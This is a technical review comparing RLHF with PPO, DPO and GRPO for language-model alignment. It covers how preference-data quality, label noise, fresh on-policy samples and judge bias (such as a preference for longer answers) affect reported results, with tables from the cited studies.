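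## How much does each method depend on good preference data?

RLHF and DPO can both learn from the same comparisons, so both are exposed to flaws in them. Four properties of the data matter:

- **Correct labels.** The response marked as preferred really is the better one.
- **Good responses.** The responses, especially the preferred ones, are of high quality.
- **Clear contrast.** The two responses in a pair differ in quality, and not mainly in something irrelevant such as length.
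- **Closeness to the model.** The responses resemble what the model in training would write.

A dataset can have some of these properties without the others. For example, the comparison about South Africa's president has a correct label and a clear contrast, but one of its answers is wrong and both came from other models.

### Fourteen datasets compared

Ivison and colleagues also used DPO to train the 13-billion-parameter TÜLU 2 separately on each of 14 preference datasets. They count UltraFeedback twice because they tried two ways of scoring it. The averages below cover six areas, including reasoning, truthfulness and safety.

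| Dataset | Source of the preferences | Pairs | Safety | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, each quality scored separately | Language model | 60,908 | 91.9 | 61.0 |
| UltraFeedback, one overall score | Language model | 60,908 | 92.1 | 60.3 |
| Nectar | Language model | 180,099 | 93.1 | 59.2 |
| HH-RLHF | People | 158,530 | 93.1 | 58.1 |
| HelpSteer | People | 9,270 | 92.5 | 58.0 |
| StackExchange | Votes on a website | 500,000 | 92.6 | 57.8 |
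| None (before DPO) | | | 91.8 | 56.8 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | People | 20,465 | 67.3 | 54.7 |
| Chatbot Arena 2024 | People | 34,269 | 58.1 | 51.5 |

Models trained on the other six datasets averaged between 56.2 and 57.2, so training on them hardly changed the overall score. The best and worst datasets are 9.5 points apart, while switching from DPO to PPO on the same data raised the score by only 0.7 points on average. The two Chatbot Arena datasets account for about half of the 9.5-point gap, but even without them, the choice of data matters more than the choice of algorithm.

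Chatbot Arena is a website where volunteers compare the answers of different models. Models trained on its data have low average scores mostly because they do poorly on safety, and Ivison and colleagues suggest that the volunteers generally preferred more toxic answers. The labels may therefore accurately record what these people liked. The same training improved instruction following, raising the score from 44.2 to 50.7 with the 2024 data.

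Dataset size mattered less than how the labels were made. HelpSteer did as well as HH-RLHF with about a seventeenth of the pairs. In HelpSteer and the better version of UltraFeedback, the annotator scores qualities such as helpfulness separately, and the response with the higher average is labelled as preferred. The two UltraFeedback rows give the most direct evidence that scoring this way helps, but the gain is only 0.7 points.

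The quality of the responses mattered surprisingly little. Ivison and colleagues used DPO to train models on three sets of 10,000 UltraFeedback pairs, with responses from the strongest, middling and weakest models. The average scores were 57.3, 58.1 and 57.5, respectively.

### Can weak answers teach a stronger model?

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison et al., 2025) argues that a model can learn from pairs in which both responses are worse than what it already writes, as long as the difference in quality between them is informative. The paper calls this difference the delta.

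The first test counted the bold section headings in each answer. Llama 3.2 3B initially wrote 5.9 on average. Fine-tuning it to imitate answers with three headings lowered the average to 4.4. DPO on pairs in which three headings were preferred to two instead raised it to 81.1, although no answer in those pairs had more than three. DPO had trained the model to add more headings rather than to aim for three, and it turned nearly every word into a heading.

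In their main experiment, Geng and colleagues used the prompts and 8-billion-parameter starting model from Tülu 3, an open model. Tülu 3's developers had collected responses from models with up to 72 billion parameters and paid about $10,000 for GPT-4o to judge them. Geng and colleagues instead paired responses from two small models and always treated the larger model's response as preferred.

| Preference data | Average score of the model that wrote the preferred responses | Average score after DPO |
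|---|---|---|
| None | | 57.2 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | Several models | 63.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |

The best pair of small models matched the original data. GPT-4o agreed 80.5% of the time with the rule that the larger model's response is better, and using GPT-4o's labels on the same responses gave a similar average of 62.9.

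A small example with invented numbers shows why this can work. Each model is represented by a vector, and its quality is the cosine of the angle between that vector and the ideal, $(1, 0, 0)$. The student is $(0.8, 0.6, 0)$, with a quality of 0.8. Two weaker models are $(0.3, 0, 0.954)$ and $(0.1, 0, 0.995)$, with qualities of 0.3 and 0.1. Adding the better weak model's vector to the student's, which is roughly what imitation does, lowers the student's quality to 0.70. Adding the better weak model's vector minus the worse one's, $(0.2, 0, -0.041)$, instead raises it to 0.86, because the errors that the weak models share almost cancel.

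The method fails if the difference between the weak models lines up with the student's own errors, which in this example are in the second component. Geng and colleagues prove for a simple classifier that this is unlikely when the vectors have many dimensions, because unrelated errors are then nearly at right angles.

The size of the quality gap between the two responses in a pair also matters. Geng and colleagues built 21 datasets from pairs of Qwen 2.5 models and had GPT-4o score the responses from 1 to 5. The benefit of training grew with the average gap in scores up to about 0.55 points, then levelled off. Pairing the 72B model with the 32B or 14B model made the student worse. Both responses became less likely during training, an effect that Razin and colleagues describe as likelihood displacement. Geng and colleagues suspect that DPO was steering the student away from two good answers.

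*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) argues that the quality of the preferred responses limits what DPO can achieve, and that contrast helps mainly by encouraging better preferred responses. Geng and colleagues' results only partly fit this. Preferred responses from the much weaker 1.5B model did produce smaller gains, but once the preferred responses were about as good as the student's own, improving them further made little difference.

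Ettinger and colleagues used the same size rule for Olmo 3, but took the preferred responses from Qwen3 32B, so they didn't test whether weak responses are enough. For the Instruct models, they also added pairs judged by a GPT model. They found that larger models write longer responses, so they limited the length difference within each pair to 100 tokens in the chat and multi-turn data.

### When the contrast is mostly style

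Length is one example of a general problem with this method. If all the preferred responses come from one model and all the rejected ones from another, any habit that distinguishes the two models also predicts the label. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, calculate how well. If the larger model shows some feature in a share $p_c$ of its responses and the smaller one in a share $p_r$, the feature alone picks out the preferred response with accuracy

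$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r|$$

If the preferred response always comes from a larger model that uses bullet points 70% of the time, and the rejected one from a smaller model that uses them 30% of the time, bullet points alone predict the right label 70% of the time. Collecting more pairs from the same two models doesn't weaken this correlation. Drawing on many models can, because the model that uses bullet points most often then sometimes writes the rejected response.

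Curci and colleagues took a dataset made for the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2, in which a language model judged responses from many models. They kept the prompts but replaced the responses with those of a single pair of models, and repeated this for several pairs. Training on the original data raised OLMo 2's average score on four benchmarks by 4.80 points, while training on single-pair data lowered it by 0.14 points on average. Six other models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, also did worse with single-pair data.

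The responses contained many shortcuts. Qwen3 4B wrote a longer response than Qwen3 0.6B in 82% of pairs, whereas the preferred response was longer in 55% of the original pairs. Responses from a pair of OLMo 2 models had almost the same length, but a simple classifier could still distinguish their maths answers well by formatting alone. During training, the implicit reward ranked far more of the single-pair data correctly than of the original data, but benchmark scores did not improve to match.

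Using nine models and no judge improved the average for three of the four models tested, but the average stayed well below the result with the original data. This supports the explanation, though Curci and colleagues didn't directly remove the style differences to see whether performance recovered.

The conflict with Geng and colleagues' results is unresolved. In one of their tests, a single pair of models also matched the original data for a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model. The two studies used different pairs, students and benchmarks, and the main experiments of Curci and colleagues didn't include the Qwen 2.5 pair that had worked best. A single pair can work, but a developer can't rely on it without checking how else the two models differ.

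An explicit reward model trained on the same pairs would be exposed to the same shortcuts.

### Data that doesn't match the model

Xu and colleagues tested how much worse DPO performs when the training responses are unlike the model's own. They used SafeRLHF, a dataset that compares each pair of responses on helpfulness and safety and marks each response as safe or unsafe. If both responses were safe, they labelled the more helpful one as preferred, and otherwise the safer one. They started with Llama 2 7B fine-tuned on Alpaca, a different dataset of instructions and answers.

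| Training | Safe responses | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 41.6% | −2.62 |
| DPO | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| DPO, after fine-tuning on SafeRLHF's safe responses | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| The same, without pairs in which both responses are unsafe | 80.8% | 2.46 |
| The same, also without pairs in which both are safe | 95.8% | −2.86 |
| Iterative DPO, fourth round | 99.9% | −2.96 |
| PPO from the original starting model | 99.5% | 1.69 |

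Fine-tuning on SafeRLHF's safe responses brings the starting model closer to the data. This raised DPO's safety rate by 16.4 percentage points, although some of the gain may come from imitating safe answers.

Removing pairs of unsafe responses then improved both scores. Even if correctly labelled, these pairs trained the model to favour one unsafe response over another. Removing pairs of safe responses, which supplied the comparisons based on helpfulness, made the model safer but much less helpful.

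Iterative DPO, with labels from a learned reward model, solved the safety problem but not the helpfulness problem. PPO scored well on both safety and helpfulness from the poorly matched starting model, and the extra fine-tuning raised its helpfulness score to 4.47. PPO trains the policy on its own responses, so a mismatch with the responses in the dataset affects it only through the reward model. All these scores come from the dataset's official evaluation models, not from people.

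Preference data can also rely too heavily on the model's own responses. *AIR* (2025) compared ways of mixing a model's own responses with those of other models, keeping the number of pairs and the distribution of quality gaps the same. Pairing one of the model's own responses with an outside one worked best, beating outside responses alone by 1.38 points and the model's own responses alone by 2.56. This may be because two responses from the same model are often similar, which makes displacement more likely.

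### Wrong labels

Label errors are common. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, cite estimates that more than a quarter of the labels in HH-RLHF are noisy. They study two kinds of noise. In one, each label flips with a fixed probability $\varepsilon$, however obvious the right answer is. In the other, the annotator prefers the better response with probability

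$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{r^*(y_w) - r^*(y_l)}{\omega}\right)$$

where a larger $\omega$ means more uncertainty. For a true reward gap of 2, the better response wins 88% of the time at $\omega = 1$ and 62% at $\omega = 4$.

When labels are flipped at random, each wrong label roughly cancels a right one. If 30 labels in 100 are wrong, they cancel 30 of the 70 right ones and leave a net signal of 40. In Im and Li's analysis, when the data is hard to separate, the number of comparisons needed to stay accurate grows in proportion to $1/(1 - 2\varepsilon)^2$, where $\varepsilon$ is the fraction of labels flipped. Compared with clean labels, this requires about 6 times as many comparisons at 30% noise, 25 times as many at 40%, and 100 times as many at 45%. If the model represents the two kinds of example very differently, and there are enough examples, accuracy can stay high until the noise rate gets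 close to 50%.

In one set of tests, Llama 3.1 8B was trained with DPO, IPO and SLiC on statements about an AI's behaviour, with between 0 and 50% of the preference labels flipped, in steps of 5 percentage points. The model stayed accurate at higher noise rates on the behaviour whose examples were easier to separate. On the behaviour whose examples were harder to separate, accuracy soon began to fall almost in a straight line towards chance. The tests measured whether the model ranked two responses correctly, not how well it wrote.

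Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, measured the quality of the responses that models wrote after training on noisy preferences. They used a reward model to estimate the probability $q$ that one UltraFeedback response is better than another. They then trained a small model, Phi-3-mini, on noisy probabilities

$$(1 - \alpha)\,q + \alpha\,(1 - q)$$

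with $\alpha$ at 0, 0.3 and 0.6. Their own method, DPO-PRO, assumes that each probability may be wrong and trains on the least favourable value within

$$q \pm \sqrt{\rho\, q(1 - q)}$$

where $\rho$ sets how cautious it is. With $\rho = 0.1$, a probability of 0.6 could be as low as 0.45, while 0.99 could fall only to 0.96. This discourages the model from becoming confident about close calls. If the data has only yes-or-no labels, $q$ is 0 or 1, the adjustment disappears, and the method is ordinary DPO unless the developer softens the labels first.

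The table shows how often GPT-4o mini chose the trained model's response over the dataset's preferred response. DrDPO is an earlier robust variant of DPO.

| Method | No noise | $\alpha = 0.3$ | $\alpha = 0.6$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 43.8% | 36.2% | 27.0% |
| DrDPO | 44.9% | 38.8% | 25.5% |
| DPO-PRO, $\rho = 0.008$ | 43.2% | 35.2% | 28.8% |

DPO lost 7.6 percentage points at the lower noise level and 16.8 at the higher one. DPO-PRO was ahead only at a noise level of 0.6, where the noise reverses the preferences and a method does better by learning less from them. At the more realistic level of 0.3, it did worse than both DPO and DrDPO on all three of the paper's measures, for every value of $\rho$ tested. However, the paper's text describes it as ahead at all noise levels on two of those measures.

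In a second task, models wrote reward functions for a maternal health programme. DPO-PRO's win rate rose from 35.3% without noise to 63.9% with noise. Robustness can't explain why noise would help so much, so these results are probably unreliable.

### Does a separate reward model smooth out noise?

Reward models and DPO use the same loss, which gives the most weight to labels that contradict what has already been learned. If either method has learned a correct score gap of 3 between two responses, another correctly labelled comparison of them has a weight of 0.05 in the gradient, while a wrongly labelled one has a weight of 0.95. The loss therefore doesn't support the common argument that individual mistakes matter less in RLHF because its reward model averages over many comparisons.

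A wrong label could affect the policy differently in the two methods. In DPO, it directly lowers the probability of a good response relative to a worse one. In RLHF, it affects the policy only through the reward model's scores for the responses the policy generates, and those scores also depend on many other comparisons.

The evidence that smoothing helps PPO cope with poor data is indirect. PPO did well on SafeRLHF without the filtering that DPO needed, but the pairs that Xu and colleagues removed were not necessarily mislabelled, and PPO also trained on fresh responses. If smoothing were important, PPO's lead over DPO should grow as the data gets worse. Ivison and colleagues compared the two methods on five datasets, and PPO led by 1.2 points on both the best, UltraFeedback, and the worst, Chatbot Arena 2023. However, these datasets differ in much more than noise.

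A proper test would flip the same labels for both methods and compare the resulting policies at each noise rate. Im and Li studied only offline methods and left online reinforcement learning as an open question.

### Adding ratings to comparisons

A comparison doesn't record how much better the preferred response was. Both responses may be excellent or both may be poor, and DPO treats the two cases alike. Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, add the difference between the two responses' ratings, $\Delta_{\text{rating}}$. The loss for their main method, RDPO, is

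$$-\log \sigma\Big(\beta \log \rho(y_w) - \beta \log \rho(y_l) - \tfrac{\beta}{\beta_1}\,\Delta_{\text{rating}}\Big)$$

Here $\rho(y)$ is the probability ratio from the DPO loss, and a smaller $\beta_1$ gives the ratings more weight. Suppose people prefer one response 73% of the time. Ordinary DPO fits this preference with an implicit reward gap of 1. If that response is also rated 1 point higher and $\beta_1 = \beta$, RDPO's target gap is 2.

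Ratings help most when one response nearly always wins. Reward gaps of 5 and 7 give win rates of 99.3% and 99.9%, so telling them apart takes hundreds of comparisons. Accurate ratings give the gap directly. In Viano and colleagues' theory, the number of comparisons that methods like DPO need grows exponentially with the range of rewards. A second method, ML-RDPO, avoids this exponential growth if the ratings are accurate enough. It adds a penalty to the DPO loss when the implicit reward gap differs from the rated one. Because the penalty is a separate term, ML-RDPO can also use pairs without ratings.

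Viano and colleagues tested the methods on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using the ratings in UltraFeedback. RDPO came first in three of six tests against DPO, IPO and other methods, and second or third in the rest. ML-RDPO still beat DPO when only half the pairs had ratings.

They also swapped the ratings of the two responses in 10% and 30% of pairs. Performance fell quickly with $\beta_1 = 1/40$ but hardly changed with $\beta_1 = 1/10$. Ratings can therefore be useful even when some are wrong, as long as the developer doesn't trust them too much. The best setting depends on how accurate the ratings are, which the developer usually has to find out by experiment.

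### Prompts without labels

Ivison and colleagues tested whether PPO's ability to use unlabelled prompts helps with school maths problems. Accuracy rose from 46% to 62% when they used a 70-billion-parameter reward model and prompts from the training set of GSM8K, a benchmark of such problems. The best result with UltraFeedback prompts was 58%.

This worked only when the reward model could judge the new responses. With the 13-billion-parameter reward model trained on UltraFeedback, maths prompts gave worse results than UltraFeedback's own prompts, possibly because the reward model generalised poorly to maths. Mixing maths and coding prompts into the general set also slightly lowered the overall average with all four reward models. In a similar run with Llama 3 8B, the average fell from 65.8 to 58.9. Unlabelled prompts are cheap to collect, but using them well may require a better reward model.

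Ordinary DPO needs two responses to each prompt and a label marking the preferred one. A judge or reward model can supply the label, as in iterative DPO, or a developer can give the prompt to a large and a small model and label the large model's response as preferred. In each case, the developer has to choose the source of the preferences and can inspect or filter the pairs before training on them. With PPO, the reward model scores new responses throughout training, so the developer has to monitor those scores as the policy changes.

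## Which method performs better in direct comparisons?

In the two broadest comparisons from 2024, PPO did better than offline DPO, by a small margin on chat and a large one on programming. Later experiments suggest that much of this lead comes from training on fresh responses generated during training, because DPO often does about as well as reinforcement learning when it also uses them.

### Dialogue and code

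Xu and colleagues compared the methods on two dialogue datasets and two programming datasets. For HH-RLHF, a large set of human comparisons of chatbot answers, they trained Llama 2 7B with each method and used GPT-4 to compare the resulting models' answers. PPO won 42% of these comparisons and DPO won 30%, with 28% tied. Iterative DPO came closer, winning 28% of comparisons to PPO's 36%.

On SafeRLHF, 98.6% of Llama 1 7B's responses were safe after PPO and all were safe after iterative DPO, but PPO scored 0.66 for helpfulness and iterative DPO scored −2.79. Llama 2 7B showed the same pattern. Ordinary DPO was also less helpful than PPO, though for Llama 2 this was partly because of how Xu and colleagues had filtered its data.

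The programming datasets, APPS and CodeContests, consist of competition problems with tests for checking whether a program is correct, so neither method needed a learned reward model. PPO's reward was 10 for a program that passed every test and 0 otherwise. For iterative DPO on APPS, the starting model wrote five programs per problem, which were sorted into preferred and rejected programs using the tests. If none passed, a correct solution from the dataset served as the preferred program.

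| Test and size of Code Llama | Fine-tuning only | Iterative DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| APPS, 7B | 30.0% | 20.9% | 29.4% |
| APPS, 13B | 33.7% | 33.0% | 36.4% |
| APPS, 34B | 38.6% | 34.2% | 44.4% |
| CodeContests, 34B | 15.2% | 3.2% | 22.4% |

The APPS figures are for introductory problems, and a problem counted as solved if at least one of five programs was correct. For CodeContests, Xu and colleagues sampled 1,000 programs per problem, ran them on the public tests and submitted ten to the hidden tests. PPO's advantage on APPS grew with model size, and the 7-billion-parameter model did no better with PPO than with fine-tuning alone.

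Training with ordinary DPO cut the model's score on CodeContests from 15.2% to zero. The model learned from correct and incorrect programs supplied with the dataset, and after one pass it wrote mostly meaningless fragments. Training had broken down, so the result is weak evidence of how well DPO would have done on these problems if training had gone normally.

### How much depended on tuning

PPO's first results on code were also poor. Xu and colleagues got from there to their final scores with three changes:

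| Training | HH-RLHF reward | APPS, introductory | CodeContests, any of 1,000 programs correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 0.532 | 38.6% | 12.0% |
| PPO, first version | 0.706 | 18.0% | 7.7% |
| With normalised advantages | 0.716 | 38.1% | 15.4% |
| Also with larger batches | 0.716 | 42.3% | 19.6% |
| Also with a moving reference policy | 0.718 | 44.4% | 21.4% |

Normalisation rescales the advantages within each batch, so that a batch with unusually large rewards doesn't cause an unusually large update. The first version used batches of 64, and larger ones average out more of the noise in individual samples. The last change moves the reference policy gradually towards the trained one. Without it, the KL penalty can hold the model too close to its starting point on tasks that need large changes.

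With its first settings, PPO scored 16 points lower than iterative DPO on introductory APPS problems, so a researcher who gave up on it early would have reached the opposite conclusion to Xu and colleagues. On dialogue, even the first version of PPO scored higher than iterative DPO's 0.678. DPO's results also vary widely with $\beta$ and the learning rate, so a fair comparison has to put similar effort into tuning both methods.

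### The same preference data for both

Ivison and colleagues compared PPO and DPO on five preference datasets, starting each run from the 13-billion-parameter TÜLU 2. For each dataset, they trained DPO and PPO's reward model on the same labelled pairs and took PPO's prompts from that dataset. The table shows PPO's score minus DPO's.

| Dataset | Reasoning | Coding | Truthfulness | Safety | Overall average |
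|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | +1.1 | +1.8 | +2.2 | −0.1 | +1.2 |
| Nectar | +5.4 | +6.6 | −8.0 | −0.7 | +0.3 |
| HH-RLHF | +1.0 | +1.7 | −2.0 | −0.6 | +0.1 |
| StackExchange | 0.0 | +4.0 | −2.0 | +0.6 | +0.6 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | −1.0 | +0.5 | −2.7 | +12.1 | +1.2 |
| Average | +1.3 | +2.9 | −2.5 | +2.3 | +0.7 |

The overall average also covers factual knowledge and instruction following, where the two methods performed almost equally. PPO performed better on every dataset, and the difference is statistically significant but small compared with PPO's extra cost.

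PPO's lead in average safety scores comes entirely from Chatbot Arena, the dataset whose labels seem to favour toxic answers. Training on that dataset lowered the safety score from 91.8 to 67.3 with DPO and to 79.4 with PPO. On the other four datasets, DPO was very slightly safer on average. In coding, more than half of PPO's lead comes from DPO making the model worse. TÜLU 2 scored 45.1 before preference training, and averaged 43.5 after DPO and 46.4 after PPO.

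Ivison and colleagues also noticed that PPO-trained models were far more likely to write out their reasoning on maths and logic problems, even when the prompt contained no worked examples. This may explain the gain in reasoning. The researchers don't explain the loss in truthfulness, most of which comes from the Nectar dataset.

### Cases where DPO won

Rafailov and colleagues' original paper on DPO found the opposite. They trained models to summarise Reddit posts, and GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time and PPO's 57% of the time. Each method used its best sampling temperature, which controls how random the output is. People who compared the two models' summaries directly preferred DPO's 58% of the time. In a second task, continuing film reviews in a positive tone, DPO got more reward than PPO at the same KL divergence, even when PPO had access to the true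 reward.

Meta also chose DPO for Llama 3, whose largest model has 405 billion parameters. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that DPO needed less compute than PPO for large models and performed better, especially on IFEval, a test of following explicit instructions. The paper gives no scores for PPO, so readers can't judge how large the difference was or how hard Meta tried to make PPO work.

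A weak reward model could explain some of these results, but not those for the film reviews, where PPO had the true reward. The choice of reward model does generally make some difference. When Ivison and colleagues replaced their 13-billion-parameter reward model with a 70-billion-parameter one, PPO's lead over DPO on UltraFeedback grew from 1.2 to 1.8 points.

Poor tuning is more plausible. With the true reward, PPO should in principle reach the best balance of reward and KL divergence that the network allows. If DPO found a better balance, PPO must have failed to reach the best one. The result on summaries is also in doubt, because PPO did better than DPO in Song and colleagues' experiments on Reddit summaries.

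Easier tasks may also have played a part. Most language models can already continue a film review in a positive tone, so training has to change little. Xu and colleagues found a much smaller gap on dialogue than on competition programming. But Meta's tasks included hard ones, so easy tasks don't explain the Llama 3 result.

A better explanation for Llama 3 is that Meta ran DPO in several rounds and collected new human comparisons between rounds, mostly of responses from its latest models. Unlike ordinary offline DPO, this version regularly gets new samples from a model close to the current policy, which is one of PPO's main advantages.

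### Explicit reward or fresh samples?

Xu and colleagues and Ivison and colleagues compared offline DPO with PPO, which adds both an explicit reward and fresh responses, so their results can't separate the effects of these two changes. Other researchers have varied them one at a time.

*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) used IPO's loss for every policy in its main experiments and varied the source of the responses. An 11-billion-parameter preference model, used in place of human raters, labelled the response pairs in four public datasets. The 770-million-parameter offline policy was trained on those pairs. The online policy generated new pairs throughout training, which were labelled by a smaller preference model trained on the same labelled data.

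At the same KL divergence, the online policy generally did better, and its best result was higher on all four datasets. Tang and colleagues searched over settings only for the offline runs, so better tuning doesn't explain the online policy's lead. But the online policy was also trained using a separate preference model, so this test alone doesn't show that fresh samples caused the lead.

In a further experiment, Tang and colleagues saved all the pairs from an online run, along with the preference model's labels, shuffled them, and trained a new policy on the result. This policy saw the same responses and labels as the online one, but in a different order, and did little better than a policy trained on the original offline data. Light shuffling did not reduce performance, but heavy shuffling did. The online policy's advantage therefore came mostly from comparing responses that it was likely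 to write at that point in training.

Tang and colleagues trained the starting policy offline on pairs of responses written by the finished online policy. These responses were much better than the original data, but the starting policy barely improved. Pairs in which at least one response came from the starting policy worked much better.

On Chatbot Arena data, however, the shuffled pairs worked nearly as well as online training. The same happened more widely when Tang and colleagues replaced IPO's loss with simple imitation of the better response in each pair. With larger policies, of up to 11 billion parameters, the gap between shuffled and online data also shrank on two of the three datasets they tried. So order may matter less for the much larger models in use today, although the gap between online training and the original offline data closed more slowly.

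In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) made PPO less online without changing the algorithm or the reward model. PPO sampled between 64 and 256 responses at a time and trained on them in batches of 64, so with larger samples the later batches came from an outdated policy. In a task that rewarded short responses, the outdated samples slowed learning, even though PPO had an explicit reward.

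In a second task, the best responses were close to the average length in the dataset, and the starting policy already wrote such responses often. Fresher samples made little difference in this task. Tajwar and colleagues conclude that fresh samples help most when good responses are unlikely under the starting policy, because training then has to move the policy further.

Tajwar and colleagues also kept the fresh samples and the reward model and changed only the loss. For each prompt, the current policy generated several responses, the reward model ranked them, and DPO trained on the resulting pairs. In the short-response task, this online DPO learned faster than PPO and reached a better result. In the average-length task, all the methods did about equally well. Both tasks are artificial, and they don't claim that online DPO would always beat PPO.

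### Online DPO and GRPO on the same rewards

The clearest test on a modern model is Meta's *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which started every run from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. A program checked final maths answers against the known ones, and an existing reward model scored chat responses. DPO trained on pairs of preferred and rejected responses chosen using these results, while GRPO used the results directly as rewards.

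The runs differed in how often Lanchantin and colleagues updated the copy of the model that writes the responses. In offline DPO, they never updated it, so the starting model wrote every response. In the semi-online versions, they synced the copy with the model being trained once every set number of steps, and in the online versions they did so after every step.

| Method | Copy updated | Math500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
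|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | | 47.4 | 33.9 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | Never | 53.7 | 36.4 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO | Every 100 steps | 58.9 | 39.3 | | |
| Semi-online DPO | Every 10 steps | 57.2 | 39.4 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| Online DPO | Every step | 58.7 | 39.6 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | Every step | 58.1 | 38.8 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

The first two benchmarks test the models trained on maths. The other two test those trained on chat, with GPT-4 as the judge for AlpacaEval 2 and GPT-4o for Arena-Hard.

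Every trained model here learned from an explicit reward, including the one trained with offline DPO. Offline and online DPO differ only in how recently the responses were generated, and switching from offline to online added 5 points on Math500 and 30 on AlpacaEval 2. Switching from online DPO to GRPO changes the loss and how many of the responses are used in training. This made no clear difference on maths, while online DPO scored higher on one chat benchmark and GRPO on the other.

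On maths, updating the copy of the model that writes the responses every 100 steps worked as well as updating it every step. Less frequent updates can reduce the cost of training because the model can write many responses in parallel. On chat, however, training became unstable when the copy was updated only every 100 steps.

On this evidence, an explicit reward is useful mainly because it can judge new responses at every training step, which people can't do. The loss that uses those judgements seems to matter less, though there can be exceptions. For example, Shi and colleagues prove that online DPO can perform worse than RLHF when the policy is too limited to express the best behaviour.

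In Xu and colleagues' programming experiments, iterative DPO did worse than fine-tuning alone. On APPS, however, it trained on programs from the starting model, supplemented where needed with the dataset's own solutions. Its data was therefore much less fresh than PPO's, so this result may not be another exception.

Fresh samples also explain only part of RL's advantage over plain imitation. *Is it RL or Data?* (2026) compares GRPO with rejection-sampling fine-tuning, in which the model writes several answers and then learns to imitate the correct ones. Both methods used the same prompts and checking program. On a synthetic counting task, GRPO scored 10.9 percentage points higher on one set of prompts. Sampling new answers for imitation in three rounds recovered only 3.2 of those points. One remaining difference is that GRPO makes wrong answers less likely, while imitation ignores them. DPO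 also learns from wrong answers, and Tajwar and colleagues found that offline DPO usually beat imitation for this reason.

### Conflicting results on DPO and GRPO

Other recent comparisons of DPO and GRPO are smaller, and their results conflict. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, trained Qwen 2.5 models with the same code and optimiser settings for each method. On GSM8K's school maths problems, the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 58.0% with a variant of GRPO, 54.4% with fine-tuning on correct solutions and 49.1% with DPO. The 0.5-billion-parameter model scored slightly higher with DPO (34.0%) than with GRPO (32.5%). Li didn't run GRPO on the larger models.

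The nine-point lead disappeared on MATH, a harder benchmark, where the five methods Li tested scored within 0.54 points of each other. Li suggests that the methods differ mainly in how well they teach the expected answer format. Before any training, the 3-billion-parameter model scored 62.9% on GSM8K when the scoring program accepted answers in any format, but only 10.7% when it required a specific one.

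Two other GRPO variants scored only 39.6% and 5.2% at 1.5 billion parameters, so the choice of variant mattered more than the choice between GRPO and DPO. Using the same learning rate for every method may also have left some poorly tuned, since the best rate for DPO may be a poor one for GRPO.

In *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026), DPO outperformed GRPO on MATH. With 500 training problems, DPO scored 74% and GRPO 70%. With 7,500, DPO scored 78% and GRPO 48%. Surprisingly, GRPO got much worse with more data. The paper attributes this to a lack of training signal, because as training went on, too many groups of attempts had no variation in reward. This problem has known remedies, so the 30-point gap is evidence about this GRPO recipe more than about GRPO in general.

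GRPO learns from fresh samples, so it has a similar difficulty when the starting model almost never writes the desired answer. *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026) tested whether models would rely on a supplied passage that contradicts what they had memorised. In models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, GRPO helped only slightly because the models rarely produced the answer from the passage, which left little to reinforce. DPO helped much more because its stored pairs already contained that answer.

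Two further comparisons weakly favour DPO. *Self-Guided Plan Extraction for Instruction-Following Tasks with Goal-Conditional Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a success rate of 0.21 for a planning model trained with DPO and 0.18 for one trained with GRPO. *StatLLaMA* (2026), which describes a model for statistics, reports switching to DPO after GRPO proved very sensitive to its settings and to the mix of training data, but the two methods were trained on different data. In Hossain and Karmaker's extraction task, fine-tuning on the correct answers helped more than either method.

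### Bias in the evaluations

Most of the chat results above depend on a language model or a reward model as the judge, and such judges have their own biases. Rafailov and colleagues found that GPT-4 chose longer and more repetitive summaries than people did, unless it was also asked which summary was more concise.

A modest bias of this kind can produce a noticeable lead. Suppose two models write equally good answers, a judge picks the longer answer 60% of the time, and one model writes the longer answer in 80% of pairs. That model wins

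$$0.8 \times 0.6 + 0.2 \times 0.4 = 0.56$$

or 56% of comparisons. Leaving out ties, PPO beat DPO in 58% of Xu and colleagues' dialogue comparisons, so a difference in length could in principle explain most of that lead.

Response length particularly complicates comparisons of online and offline training. In Lanchantin and colleagues' chat experiments, responses generally grew longer during online and semi-online training because the reward model scored longer responses higher. To limit this effect, the researchers used a length-adjusted score to choose which version of each model to test, and the AlpacaEval 2 results are also adjusted for length. Neither correction covers other features that a judge might overrate, such as a confident tone or heavy formatting.

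Ivison and colleagues found that as a single PPO run went on, the model kept improving on AlpacaEval, which uses a language model as the judge, but got worse on GSM8K and IFEval. Someone using only GSM8K to decide when to stop training would therefore have stopped much earlier than someone using only AlpacaEval.

Scoring with a reward model can bias a comparison in another way. Xu and colleagues scored the SafeRLHF results with evaluation models released alongside the dataset. They didn't use those models in training, but if the evaluation models and PPO's reward model learned the same mistakes from similar data, exploiting those mistakes would raise PPO's scores. Offline DPO would benefit less because it has no reward model to exploit.

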